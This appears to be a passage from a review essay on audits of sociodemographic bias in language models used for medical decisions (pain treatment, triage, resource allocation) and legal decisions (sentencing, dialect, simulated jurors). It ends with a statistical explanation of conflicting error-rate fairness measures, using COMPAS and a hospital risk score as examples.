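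Some of this may be warranted. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, and a hospital has good reason to admit a patient who would otherwise recover on the street. Bisexual people also have higher rates of depression, but few clinicians would order a mental-health assessment for that reason if someone came in with abdominal pain.

A more technical worry is that the researchers compared labelled patients with an unlabelled control. Adding a label also lengthens the description, and extra detail of any kind can change a model's answer. Panda, Bose and Joshi (2026), in *Reliability Auditing for Downstream LLM tasks in Psychiatry*, had four models estimate the risk that invented psychiatric patients would need hospital care, then added up to 50 irrelevant facts, such as eye colour or a liking for chocolate. The average risk score rose. As more facts were added, the scores also moved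 further from their starting point under every prompt for GPT-4o mini, but under few prompts for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The length of the labels alone cannot explain what Omar and colleagues found, because different labels had different effects. "High income" and "low income" add about the same number of words, but one raised the level of testing and the other lowered it. Phi-3.5-mini recommended mental-health assessments about 8% less often for Arab and Asian patients than for the unlabelled control. Comparing two labelled patients would still have been a cleaner test.

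*Sociodemographic Bias in Large Language Model–Assisted Gastroenterology* (Levartovsky, Omar and colleagues, 2025), by some of the same researchers, later repeated the design with 100 gastroenterology cases, ten models and 136,000 answers. The clearest differences were again in mental-health referral, but they were far smaller than in the earlier study. The odds of a referral were 63% higher for unhoused Black patients than for the control, 49% higher for low-income patients and 50% higher for Black transgender women.

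### Pain treatment

Pain treatment is an obvious place to look for racial bias because American clinicians have long undertreated pain in minority patients. Hoffman, Trawalter and colleagues (2016) found that half of a sample of white medical students and residents believed myths about how Black and white bodies differ. Those who believed the myths also rated a Black patient's pain lower. A model trained on such clinicians' writing could also underrate Black patients' pain.

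In November 2026, Young and Matthews tested whether a patient's race and sex affect how language models assess and treat pain. They drafted six cases of acute pain with Claude's help and added 50 from Q-Pain, a public set written by a clinician. Each case appeared with eight patients, one for every combination of four races and two sexes. The prompt either stated race and sex or implied them with a name. The models rated the patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid. Young and Matthews then compared the answers for each patient with those for the white man in the same case. They tested 24 configurations of 17 models, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash.

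In the pilot, the first version of the cases included the patient's own pain rating, and the models copied it in 61% to 100% of answers, depending on the model. A copied number cannot reveal bias, so the researchers replaced the rating with observed behaviour, such as pacing or grimacing.

Of 1,386 comparisons in the panel study, 25 were significant at the usual 5% threshold, and none remained significant after correction for the total number of tests. Six remained significant under a weaker correction that accounted only for the seven comparisons within each model and condition. All six favoured Black patients and came from prompts that stated race outright. Four were pain ratings about 0.15 to 0.17 points higher, a difference too small to matter to a patient. In the other two, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash with step-by-step reasoning switched on offered opioids to Black men and Black women about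 ten percentage points more often than to white men.

The evidence of equal treatment is much stronger for pain ratings than for opioids. On the Q-Pain cases, the researchers could rule out a difference of more than a quarter of a point in 237 of 238 comparisons of pain ratings, but they could rule out a difference of more than five percentage points in only 170 of 238 comparisons of opioid offers. On the six cases they had drafted themselves, the first round of tests left them unable to rule out opioid differences of about 20 points. In one emergency department, 45% of women and 56% of men with similar pain scores received an opioid, a gap of 11 points. With the Q-Pain cases, the researchers would probably have detected a gap that large in most of the models, but they could have missed a gap of three or four points.

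The choice of model and installation affected the recommended dose much more than the patient's race did. Llama 3.2 recommended the high opioid dose for the white man in 93% of answers and Gemma 3 in 6%. Gemma 3 recommended the high dose about 25 percentage points more often through a commercial service than in a compressed copy on the researchers' own machine. The two set-ups also differed in software and prompt format, so compression may not explain the difference.

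Young and Matthews's study has several weaknesses. They did not preregister their hypotheses and finalized them after seeing the first results. No clinician reviewed the six drafted cases. In all 50 Q-Pain cases the expert's answer was to offer a low-dose opioid, and about half of the configurations offered an opioid to nearly everyone. The test therefore provides little evidence about doubtful requests, where a clinician's trust in the patient matters most. The models also answered in a short fixed format, so the study did not test longer notes, where bias could appear differently.

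### Triage and the sharing of scarce care

Earlier in 2026, the same two researchers had reported a less reassuring result on emergency triage in *EQUITRIAGE*. When they swapped the patient's sex, five proprietary models changed their decisions in 9.9% to 43.8% of pairs. The lowest rate is within the range of noise floors that Bellibatlu and colleagues measured for clinical models, and the highest is well above it. However, the tasks differ, and a flip rate does not show which sex fared worse.

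Jarrett, Yun and colleagues (2026) used a stronger design, judging changes in triage priority against patients' actual outcomes. Young and Matthews report that psychiatric history, homelessness, substance use, frequent earlier visits and age all led to harmful changes in priority, while race, language and insurance did not. But Lee, Shang and colleagues (2026), in *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias*, found gaps in triage tests for particular combinations of race and sex.

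Triage sorts patients one at a time. When two patients compete for one place, the effects can be dramatic. Gandhi and Balas (2026), in *Social Status and Clinical Resource Allocation by a Large Language Model*, gave a GPT-5 chat model 30,618 choices between two patients in October 2025. The prize was something scarce, such as an early specialist appointment or a grant for rehabilitation equipment. The prompt stated that both patients had the same clinical need, prognosis and expected benefit, and the model had to pick one. With no difference between the patients, each would win half the time once the order of presentation was balanced. The changes from that 50% were:

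| Patient's description | Change in chance of being chosen (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Indigenous rather than white | +30.7 |
| Black rather than white | +16.3 |
| Asian rather than white | +12.8 |
| Woman rather than man | +6.8 |
| Unemployed rather than in hourly service work | −2.6 |
| Aged 90 rather than 60 | −8.9 |
| Major donor rather than non-donor | −18.0 |
| Friend of a hospital leader rather than no connection | −19.4 |
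| High-status job rather than hourly service work | −19.5 |

This is roughly the reverse of what happens in hospitals, where wealthy and well-connected people tend to be seen sooner. However, the model did not consistently favor disadvantaged people, since it also gave lower priority to the very old and slightly lower priority to the unemployed.

The model chose the patient listed first 76.6% of the time, regardless of the descriptions. This explains why the paper's odds ratios look more extreme than the percentages. The odds ratio for Black patients was about 8, which would raise an even chance to 89%. Averaged over both orders, however, the model chose Black patients only 66% of the time, because it picked the first patient so often that the description could change fewer choices. Gandhi and Balas tested one model on one day, and they acknowledge that forcing a choice between clinically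 equal patients probably exaggerates the effect. With no clinical reason to prefer either patient, the model could use only the social details or the order. A real system could declare a tie, draw lots or refer the choice to a person.

Liu and colleagues tested three Chinese models, Qwen, Ernie and Baichuan, on 19 clinical cases, varying the patient's sex, ethnicity, education, income and insurance. They ran each version of a case 25 times. The rank the models gave the correct diagnosis changed significantly in 11 of the 19 cases, but no group consistently fared worse. In the most extreme example, Qwen included panic attack among its top three diagnoses 98.3% of the time for a patient with a primary education and 30.8% of the time for the same patient with a degree.

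The clearest pattern was that the models advised sending uninsured patients to another hospital 4.5 percentage points more often, mainly because of Qwen. In a separate test, the models agreed slightly more with giving pain treatment to men than to women, by 0.13 points on a five-point scale in one case and 0.17 in another. Their advice on advanced imaging did not vary with any of the five characteristics, unlike in the Mount Sinai study.

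### Why the results conflict

Both sets of results could be correct, since much of the apparent conflict comes from comparing different attributes and decisions. Omar and colleagues found their largest effects for housing, sexual orientation and gender identity, none of which Young and Matthews tested. The two studies overlap on race, where Omar and colleagues' combined effect on urgency was under two percentage points. With 50 cases, Young and Matthews could not reliably have detected a difference that small in opioid decisions.

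Measured bias can depend on the decision being tested, even when the models and patients stay the same. Omar and colleagues asked models about urgency and mental health in the same emergency cases, and the effects differed by an order of magnitude. An audit that covered only urgency would have missed the largest problem in their data.

Differences in statistical analysis also explain some of the disagreement. A less careful analysis of the pain study could have reported its 25 results below the 5% threshold as 25 biases. Liu and colleagues' 45,600 answers on diagnosis and treatment came from only 19 cases, so the 0.8-point difference in referrals by income may look more certain than it is. The insurance effect is better supported because it was significant in 16 of the 19 cases when they were analyzed separately.

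Newer models are not reliably fairer, although they did better on the Q-Pain cases, where GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated pain differently by race and sex and the models of 2026 mostly did not. A separate team led by Cameron Young had already found no such effect in GPT-4 and Gemini in 2024, using 40 real patient cases. But the GPT-5 model that Gandhi and Balas tested, which was newer than both, showed very large racial effects on a different task.

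Another possibility is that social details sway a model mainly when the medical facts don't determine the answer. The allocation experiment fits this explanation, since it made the two patients clinically equal. In the pain study, the clinical case accounted for 79% to 99% of the variation in each model's pain ratings on the Q-Pain cases, leaving little variation for race to explain.

*Large language model bias auditing for periodontal diagnosis using an ambiguity-probe methodology* (Nantakeeratipat, 2026) is the only direct test of whether ambiguity affects bias. It gave GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro ten clear cases of gum disease and five with missing or contradictory findings, each with 42 patient descriptions. Neither model showed a significant effect of ethnicity, age, gender, income or access to care in either type of case. Five ambiguous cases are too few to settle whether ambiguity matters,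 and staging gum disease may involve few stereotypes.

The way a prompt signals race probably matters less here than in the experiments on everyday advice. All six differences that survived the correction in the pain study came from explicit labels, but DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning off, rated Black men's pain 0.147 points higher with a label and 0.140 points higher with only a name. The name result failed the correction because it was less certain. A single name can also distort the results. Gemma 3 at first seemed to rate every other group's pain higher than white men's, but the researchers traced most of the gap to one of the two white male names, Greg Baker.

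Finally, experimenters find more failures when they search for them. In *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine*, Pan, Jian and colleagues (2025) had an automated attacker pick the change most likely to alter each answer. Changes of identity altered the answer about 24% of the time, compared with 81% for an added sentence that appealed to authority, recent experience or a similar mental shortcut.

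### Whether more care is better care

Omar and colleagues found that models were more likely to recommend urgent or invasive care for Black and unhoused patients. They describe this as perpetuating existing disparities, but whether it helps or harms those patients depends on what they needed. Someone with a heart attack benefits from being seen sooner, while an unnecessary invasive procedure brings pain, cost and a risk of complications. When patients are in a queue, even an error that helps one group delays care for others.

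A mental-health assessment can also help or harm a patient. It may detect an illness that everyone else has missed, or it may lead staff to blame a physical symptom on the patient's mind, a familiar problem for people with psychiatric histories. The patients in the Mount Sinai study were invented, so there were no outcomes to show whether the assessments would have helped or harmed them.

The same recommendation can have opposite meanings in different health systems. Liu and colleagues note that GPT-4's referrals tended to be to a specialist or a better-equipped hospital, but they interpret the Chinese models' referrals of uninsured patients as a way of turning away people who might not pay. A simple count of referrals would not show this difference.

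An expert's answer for each case helps show which group a model treats worse. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, with reasoning on, offered opioids to 84% of white men in the Q-Pain cases and to about 94% of Black men. The Q-Pain expert would have offered opioids in every case, so judged by the expert's answers, the model undertreated white men more often. Young and Matthews caution that the expert's answer is not a standard of care. In a set of cases where opioids were unwise, the same ten-point gap would mean that the model treated Black men worse.

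Expert answers cannot show which patient the model should have chosen in the allocation experiment, because both had an equal claim. Gandhi and Balas point out that some ethical theories would allow a hospital to favour people whom society has treated badly, while strict clinical neutrality would forbid it. They object mainly that the model applied a preference nobody had chosen or stated. A hospital could openly adopt and defend a policy of giving Indigenous patients priority, but it could not easily defend a preference of 31 percentage points that it did not know its software had.

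### Answers judged by people

Multiple-choice tests miss bias in what a model writes. Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) assembled EquityMedQA, seven sets of medical questions designed to draw out unfair answers. They had people with different backgrounds, including physicians and health-equity experts, rate the replies. *Detecting Sociodemographic Biases* used a program to count the topics in 9,600 nursing care plans that GPT-4 wrote for 96 patient profiles, and senior nurses rated 500 of the plans for qualities such as safety and completeness.

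Chang, Farah and colleagues (2025) at Stanford ran a red-teaming exercise, in which testers deliberately try to make a system fail. Eighty clinicians, engineers and medical students wrote 382 clinical prompts for GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4 with internet access. Six medical reviewers examined the 1,146 answers, and when two disagreed, a third decided. They judged 19.8% of the answers inappropriate for some reason, such as a false statement or a breach of privacy. They marked 72 answers, or 6.3%, as biased, meaning they discriminated by identity or repeated a false stereotype. GPT-3.5 produced 30 of these, GPT-4 produced 20, and GPT-4 with internet access produced 22.

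The testers were trying to provoke failures, so 6.3% is not an estimate of how often ordinary users would get a biased answer. Reviewers who read a single answer also cannot tell whether the model would have answered differently for another patient. An answer that advises a Black woman to rest and take paracetamol contains no stereotype, but it would be evidence of bias if the model recommended an urgent scan for a white man with the same symptoms. Auditors therefore find different faults by reading single answers than by running paired tests.

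### Models as judges of bias

Expert review is slow and expensive, so auditors have begun to ask whether language models could do it. In *Using Large Language Models to Audit Model Healthcare Biases*, Ansari, Fanous and colleagues had four models judge the Stanford answers and compared the results with the reviewers' labels. Across several wordings of the request, GPT-4o wrote a critique of each answer and then identified 58% of the biased answers from GPT-4 and correctly cleared 89% of the others. A smaller model, o1-mini, identified 34% and cleared 93%.

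GPT-4 gave 20 biased and 362 acceptable answers. A judge with GPT-4o's error rates would catch about 12 of the 20 and wrongly flag about 38 of the 362. About one flag in four would be correct, which is close to the 23% that Ansari and colleagues measured. The judge would agree with the experts on about 88% of all answers, but a judge that never flagged anything would agree on 95%. Overall agreement is therefore a nearly useless measure when biased answers are rare.

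GPT-4o's success at detecting biased answers depended heavily on the wording of the prompt. When told to work through the material "in manageable parts step by step, summarizing and analyzing as we go", it caught every biased answer, and 87% of its flags were correct. With the other prompts, only 16% to 21% of its flags were correct. One of these prompts also told the model to think step by step, yet the model caught only 65% of the biased answers. Such a large gain from a small change in wording needs replication on other data, particularly since the human reviewers sometimes disagreed with each other.

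The models in this test are now old, and current ones may well be better judges. But a judge trained on the same kind of text as the model it examines may still share its blind spots, a possibility Ansari and colleagues also raise. An auditor can use a model to choose which answers people should read first, but people also have to read a random sample of the answers it clears to estimate how many biased ones it misses.

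## Experiments on legal decisions

Most experiments on legal bias concern criminal punishment, probably because prison terms are easy to compare in months. However, nothing that happens after sentencing shows that a burglary deserved 26 months rather than 30, whereas doctors can often check a recommendation against what later happened to the patient.

### 1,100 Chinese judgments

Hu, Xue and colleagues (2025) ran the largest of these experiments in *LLMs on Trial*. Their test set, JudiFair, is based on 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments. Legal experts on the team listed 65 factors that should not affect a sentence, with 161 possible values between them. Putting each value into each judgment gives 177,100 altered versions. Twenty-five of the factors concern the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's ethnicity or savings. The other 40 concern the proceedings, including the level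 of the court, whether the trial was broadcast online, and the judge's religion or wealth. The researchers left out cases where Chinese law makes a factor relevant, as a defendant's occupation can be in a bribery case.

Hu and colleagues prompted each model to act as a judge and return only a sentence, without reasons. They sent every version in a separate request. The study covered 16 models, mostly small or medium-sized ones such as Gemini Flash 1.5 and Llama 3.1 8B. Newer models have since replaced them. The main results come from 15 of the models at temperature zero.

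### Inconsistency, bias and unequal inaccuracy

The first of the paper's three measures, inconsistency, is the flip rate for sentences, averaged over all the factors. It ranged from 7.5% for GLM 4 Flash to 59% for LFM 40B, and 13 of the 15 models were below 22%. The measure does not subtract the flips that random variation alone would cause. When the researchers raised the temperature to 1, Nova Lite's inconsistency rose from 19% to 84%, so most of the inconsistency at that setting must be noise.

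Bias, the second measure, means that a factor moves sentences in a consistent direction. Hu and colleagues estimated it with a regression for each factor:

ln(*sentence* + 1) = *γ* + *α* × *altered* + *case* + *error*

The sentence is measured in months, and *altered* is 1 for the changed version and 0 for the reference version. The term *case* is a fixed effect, a separate constant for each judgment. It absorbs everything that stays the same between versions, so the regression compares only versions of the same case. The coefficient *α* is the average difference in log sentence length between the changed and reference versions. A value of 0.108 means a sentence about 11% longer (*e* to the power 0.108 is 1.114), which would add nearly seven months to a five-year term.

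The researchers made 96 such comparisons for each model, using a 10% significance threshold. Chance alone would make about ten per model look significant. Fourteen models had between 19 and 39 significant results, while LFM 40B had 12, which chance could explain.

The third measure, unequal inaccuracy, measures whether a model's predictions are further from the real sentence for one group than for another. Suppose the real sentence is 150 months whether the defendant is a man or a woman, and the model predicts 100 months for the man and 200 for the woman. The model is heavily biased against the woman, but its inaccuracy is equal because it is off by 50 months in both cases. If it predicted 150 months for the man and 200 for the woman, it would be both biased and unequally inaccurate.

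This third measure has a weakness when the defendants are invented variants. If the researchers turn a male defendant into a woman, no court has sentenced that woman, so the benchmark is still the man's sentence. The models tended to give sentences that were too long, so a detail that lengthened the sentence usually increased the error too. For example, Mistral NeMo gave women sentences 8% longer than men, and its error for women was 5.2 months larger. The third measure therefore partly repeats the second. A true comparison of error rates would need real men and women, each with their own court sentence.

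### Which details moved the sentence

The changes below come from the paper's coefficients for four of the models. A dash means no significant effect at the 10% threshold.

| Change to the case | Gemini Flash 1.5 | Mistral NeMo | GLM 4 | Phi 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant a woman rather than a man | +11% | +8% | −3% | −3% |
| Defendant from an ethnic minority rather than Han Chinese | −12% | −13% | +2% | – |
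| Defendant with no savings rather than a million yuan | −5% | −12% | −5% | −6% |
| High court rather than primary court | +3% | +5% | +7% | +7% |
| Compulsory measures before trial rather than none | – | +10% | +6% | +9% |
| Judge with no savings rather than a million yuan | +12% | – | +7% | +9% |

Hu and colleagues' detailed results do not support their claim that, when a defendant's sex affects the sentence, models generally treat women more leniently, as earlier research found people do. Six of the nine models listed with a significant effect gave women longer sentences. The larger version of Qwen2.5 gave women sentences 4% shorter, while the smaller version gave them sentences 11% longer. Hu and colleagues also write that models tend to penalise rural household registration, as Chinese courts do, but their tables compare local with non-local registration, and the four models with a significant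 effect were evenly split on its direction. The evidence that models reproduce the known prejudices of courts is therefore weak, though many models are clearly influenced by details that should not matter.

Some effects make no sense even as prejudice. LFM 7B gave sentences about 40% shorter when the judge had no savings, whereas Gemini Flash 1.5 gave longer ones. Real case files almost never mention a judge's savings, so this result is more a sign of the models' poor judgment than a likely source of injustice.

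The effects of court level and compulsory measures are easier to explain and more likely to occur in practice. Higher courts usually try more serious crimes, and compulsory measures, which restrict a suspect's freedom before trial, may suggest a serious case. A model trained on judgments could learn to associate both with long sentences. But the file already contains the facts of the crime, so the model would count the crime's seriousness twice. Someone whom the police detained before trial would get a longer sentence partly because of the detention. An auditor who tested only race and sex would miss this effect, which could still hurt one group more if the police detained its members more often.

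### Accuracy and its link with bias

The models' sentences differed from the real ones by an average of 65 months, and the average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be off by at most 100%, so many of the errors must have been large overestimates. Such a model's general severity would be a greater risk to a defendant than most of the biases in the table.

Hu and colleagues found that the more accurate models were biased on more factors, and they suggest that a model picks up judges' prejudices as it learns to predict their sentences. This is plausible, but the evidence depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had the largest errors and the fewest biased factors. In the published figures, the correlation between a model's average error in months and its number of biased factors is −0.70. Without LFM 40B it is −0.42, which chance could easily produce among 14 models.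 Noise is a simpler explanation, because erratic predictions have larger errors and also make any consistent bias harder to detect by regression. Noise probably also explains why the researchers detected fewer biases at the higher temperature.

A model's size, release date, and country of origin did not predict how many biases it had. Fifteen models are too few to rule out a modest effect of any of these.

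Several of the same researchers have turned the test into free software called JustEva. A user connects a model, runs it on the JudiFair cases or on new ones, and gets the three measures as tables and charts. *JustEva* (Xue, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) reports results for three models, but the figures are the same as in the original study, so they are not an independent replication.

### Dialect and the verdict

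The best-known experiment on race and criminal judgment, reported in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024), varied the defendant's dialect without mentioning race. Models had to convict or acquit a defendant of an unspecified crime, and the only evidence was a text by the defendant in either African American English ("I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream") or standard American English. The models convicted 68.7% of the African American English speakers and 62.1% of the standard American English speakers. In a second experiment, the defendant had committed first-degree murder, and the models sentenced 27.7% of the African American English speakers to death rather than life imprisonment, compared with 22.8% of the standard American English speakers.

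These figures are now mostly of historical interest because GPT-2, a model from 2019, accounted for half of the test configurations behind the conviction rates, while GPT-4, the newest model in the study, accounted for only an eighth. The task was also strange, since a remark about bad dreams is not grounds for a conviction. The more lasting finding is that human feedback made GPT-3.5's stated opinions of African Americans more positive than GPT-3's but did not clearly reduce the negative associations with the dialect. A developer who checked only what the model said about race would have wrongly concluded that training had removed the bias.

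No one seems to have published a rerun of the conviction test on current models. Researchers have instead tested whether somewhat newer models still react to the dialect. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three models, including DeepSeek-V3, rate 2,019 pairs of tweets that had the same meaning, with one tweet in each pair written in the dialect. The models rated the dialect versions as less intelligent, less polite and more aggressive. The gap grew when the prompt showed both versions together, and grew again when it named the dialect. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) covers 19 models and reports that dialect affects ratings such as how educated or hireable a writer seems.

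Rewording alone could produce some of these differences, as it did in the medical exam questions. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) checks for this. The researchers translated posts from the dialect into standard English and back, and kept only those that a model labelled the same way before and after. In 13% to 48% of these posts, depending on the model, the label for the writer's mood still changed with the dialect.

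Models evidently still respond to the dialect, but nobody has shown how much that matters when a case file contains real evidence, such as fingerprints or an alibi. Harm is most likely when a model summarizes witness statements or police interviews, because these contain the speaker's own words.

### Simulated jurors

*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) used a trial transcript, which is closer to a real case than a tweet is. The transcript came from a 2023 experiment in which people acted as jurors in a sexual assault case. It was eight pages long and had 24 versions, which varied the defendant's race (Black or white), the defendant's job (landscaper or dentist), the number of accusers (one or five) and how long they had waited to report (5, 20 or 35 years). GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each judged every version 32 times, for a total of 2,304 verdicts.

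The models convicted in 21% of cases and people in 49%, although the models gave a slightly higher average probability of guilt. Their probabilities also varied far less than people's. Like the human jurors, the models were harsher on white defendants. The paper says that white defendants were 1.58 times more likely to be found guilty, but 1.58 is an odds ratio, which at these conviction rates corresponds to convicting roughly 24% of white defendants and 18% of Black defendants. The number of accusers had a much larger effect, with an odds ratio of 18, which corresponds to a conviction rate of about 3% with one accuser and 39% with five. Whether the effect of accusers counts as bias is partly a legal question. Several independent accusers are some evidence of guilt, but most legal systems restrict how far a jury may rely on other allegations.

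Before each verdict, the models answered nine questions, including how worried they were about appearing racist. That question could easily have revealed the purpose of the test. But a pilot without the nine questions had found the same bias against white defendants, so the questions probably did not cause it.

The format of the question changed the result here too. When the models read one transcript at a time, they convicted the dentist slightly more often than the landscaper. When o1 saw both together, it always chose the landscaper as more likely to be guilty. o1's estimates of guilt also changed the most with the number of accusers and the delay, although Sun and colleagues had expected it to show the least bias because it reasons at length before answering. All 24 versions describe a single alleged crime, so the results may not hold for a robbery or a fraud.

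### Prestige and sympathy for victims

Liu (2026), in *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, tested whether five models from 2025, including ChatGPT 5 and Claude Sonnet 4, see victims as more virtuous and are swayed by prestige, as people are. The models rated a student's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when a classmate had broken the student's iPad than when the iPad was intact, compared with a 0.5-point difference among people. Liu did not test whether a higher rating for the victim leads to a longer sentence for the offender.

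The prestige tests asked models to sentence a defendant in an embezzlement case. DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor a sentence about a year longer than a receptionist's. In three other models, the gap was about three months or less, and which defendant got the longer sentence varied. Claude gave no usable answer. In studies with human participants, the prestigious defendant's sentence was about eight months longer.

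In a discrimination claim against an employer, all five models awarded more when the company was prestigious, from 1.6 to 3.1 times as much. The highest ratio, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, may be due to chance, because Liu averaged only ten answers per condition and one of Gemini's awards was $325 million. Without that award, the ratio would fall to about 1.9, close to the other models' ratios. Higher awards against prestigious companies may be partly legitimate, since employees of a leading firm may have lost higher salaries, and American courts can consider a defendant's wealth when they set punitive damages.

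### What the right sentence is

These experiments leave open what the models should have answered. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers* (2026), accepted by the criminology journal *Justice Quarterly*, uses human judges as the standard. It compares versions of GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied less than the judges' and were on average closer to the judges' mean than the judges' own sentences were. The study concludes that properly prompted models may sentence more accurately than people.

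The consistency is an advantage, since two people who commit the same crime should not get different sentences because they were assigned different judges. The conclusion about accuracy is weaker. Suppose five judges would give 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 years for the same crime. They are on average 2.4 years away from their mean of 6, while a model that always answers 4 years is only 2 years away. But if the right sentence is 8 years, the model is off by 4 years and the judges by 2.8 on average. So a model closer to the mean is not always closer to any plausible right answer, as the study argues it is. The judges' errors also partly cancel out across many defendants, whereas the model repeats the same error each time.

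Agreement with judges also isn't evidence of fairness between groups. If courts have given one group 66 months and another 60 for the same crime, a model that predicts every sentence perfectly will reproduce the six-month gap, and one that treats the groups equally will look less accurate. Any test based on past judgments would have this problem, including JudiFair when it uses real sentences as the benchmark.

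A paired test needs no right answer, but a model that added five years to every defendant's sentence would pass it. An auditor therefore also needs an outside standard for how severe the punishment should be. One option is the range that the statute or sentencing guideline allows, although it may be wide. Another is the sentences chosen by a panel of judges who read the files without the defendant's name, race or other protected attributes. Hiding these details would remove the most direct source of prejudice, but not the effect of past policing on a defendant's criminal record.

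### Beyond Chinese criminal law

The method behind JudiFair would work in any country with published judgments, but its numerical results are much less likely to apply elsewhere. The study classifies ethnicity as Han or minority, so its results are little help in predicting how a model would treat Black defendants in Chicago or London. Household registration and Communist Party membership have no close equivalent in most other countries. The models also read Chinese documents and chose a prison term within Chinese law. The direction of a bias differs between models, and this finding is the most likely to apply elsewhere because it also appears in the medical experiments.

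The evidence is indirect even for Chinese courts. Hu and colleagues tested general models, not the specialised systems that courts in Shenzhen and elsewhere use. In the court that Liu and Li studied, judges usually decided first and then had the model write the reasons. A test that measures only the length of sentences in months would miss a model that wrote more persuasive reasons for convicting one group than another.

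Outside criminal trials, there is much less to go on. Liu's discrimination claim is a single civil dispute with ten answers per condition, and the paired tests of everyday legal advice covered only simple questions, such as whether an employer was breaking the law. None of these experiments deals with asylum, bail or family law, and results from sentencing are a poor substitute:

- **Asylum** decisions often depend on whether an official believes the applicant's story, which may arrive through an interpreter. The dialect results suggest that its wording could matter.
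- **Bail** depends on a prediction about whether the defendant will return to court or commit another crime, so an auditor would have to compare error rates as well as paired decisions.
- **Family** courts often weigh two parents' accounts against each other, the side-by-side format in which Kondapally and colleagues found the larger dialect bias.

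## Evidence from real cases and whole systems

Error rates for bail decisions can come only from records of what defendants did afterwards, which invented cases don't have. Invented cases also contain only what the researcher thought to include, whereas real cases include patients who leave out a symptom and judges who ignore the software. The mix of ages, illnesses and criminal records in a real population also determines how many people a fault will hurt.

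Bias is harder to isolate in real records than in a paired test, because the groups in real records differ in many ways at once. If a hospital's records show that fewer Black patients reach a specialist, the cause could be the tool, the patients' illnesses or the way staff recorded their symptoms.

Most of the evidence from real decisions comes from older tools that are not language models, such as COMPAS, the hospital score, and the bail and sentencing scores discussed below. These tools take a fixed list of facts and return a score. The arithmetic of their errors applies to any tool that sorts people into two groups, including a language model that decides which patients need emergency care, but we can't infer the size of a language model's biases from theirs.

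### Why error rates conflict

Suppose a tool labels defendants as having a high or low risk of reoffending. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines several measures by which people have judged whether such a tool is fair. Three of them matter most here:

- The **false-positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people who do not reoffend whom the tool labels high risk.
- The **false-negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people who do reoffend whom the tool labels low risk.
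- The **positive predictive value** (PPV) is the share of people with a high-risk label who do reoffend.

Making all three equal across groups is generally impossible when the groups have different base rates, meaning that a larger share of one group reoffends.

In a hypothetical example, a tool assesses 1,000 people from group A, half of whom will reoffend, and 1,000 from group B, a fifth of whom will. In both groups, the tool misses 30% of reoffenders, and 70% of the people it labels high-risk will reoffend.

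| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People who reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Reoffenders with a high-risk label | 350 | 140 |
| People who do not reoffend | 500 | 800 |
| Non-reoffenders with a high-risk label | 150 | 60 |
| False-positive rate | 30% | 7.5% |

In group A, the 350 correct high-risk labels are 70% of the total, so the other 150 are wrong. The same calculation gives 60 wrong labels in group B. Group A has 500 harmless people and group B has 800, so a harmless person is four times as likely to be wrongly labeled high-risk in group A (30%) as in group B (7.5%).

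The general formula follows the same steps. If *p* is the base rate, correct high-risk labels go to a share *p*(1 − FNR) of the group. For every correct label there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones. Dividing by the share of people who do not reoffend, 1 − *p*, gives

FPR = [*p*/(1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV)/PPV] × (1 − FNR).

When PPV and FNR are the same for both groups, only *p*/(1 − *p*) differs. It is 1 for group A and 0.25 for group B. The false-positive rates can then be equal only if the high-risk labels are always right.

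An auditor could require equal false-positive rates instead, but then a high-risk label would be less reliable for group B. If the tool wrongly flagged 30% of the harmless people in group B too, that group would have 240 wrong high-risk labels and the same 140 correct ones. The label would then be right 37% of the time in group B and 70% of the time in group A, so a judge who gave it the same weight for both would be too hard on group B.

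The 2016 dispute over COMPAS was a conflict of this kind. ProPublica counted scores above 4 out of 10 as high risk, and found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get such a score. COMPAS's developer, Northpointe, replied that a high score was about equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova reanalysed the records of 6,150 defendants from Broward County, Florida, and confirmed both findings. Among them, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended within two years, so a score with equal predictive value had to have unequal error rates. With equal false-negative rates, the formula gives a false-positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. The real ratio was closer to two because COMPAS also missed a smaller share of Black reoffenders.

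Northpointe's arithmetic was correct, but that does not make the score fair. Chouldechova calculated how unequal false positive rates affect punishment when a high-risk label brings a harsher penalty. If the label adds 12 months to a sentence, people in group A of the example who would not reoffend serve an extra 3.6 months on average, compared with 0.9 months in group B. The base rates may also be wrong, since court records show only the offences the police discover. If officers watch one group more closely, its measured base rate will be too high, and a score that looks equally accurate for both groups may overstate that group's risk.

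Which error matters most depends on how the tool is used. In triage, a false negative is an emergency that the tool treats as routine, so an auditor might reasonably prioritize equal false-negative rates across groups and tolerate more false alarms in the group with more emergencies.

### A hospital score that predicted cost

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that hospitals use to choose patients for extra care, such as dedicated nurses and additional appointments. Patients are harmed when their score is too low, because they can miss out on this care. The researchers had records for 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital, and they knew the score's inputs and the outcome it predicted. Patients above the 97th percentile qualified automatically. At that cut-off, Black patients had an average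 of 4.8 active chronic conditions and white patients had 3.8.

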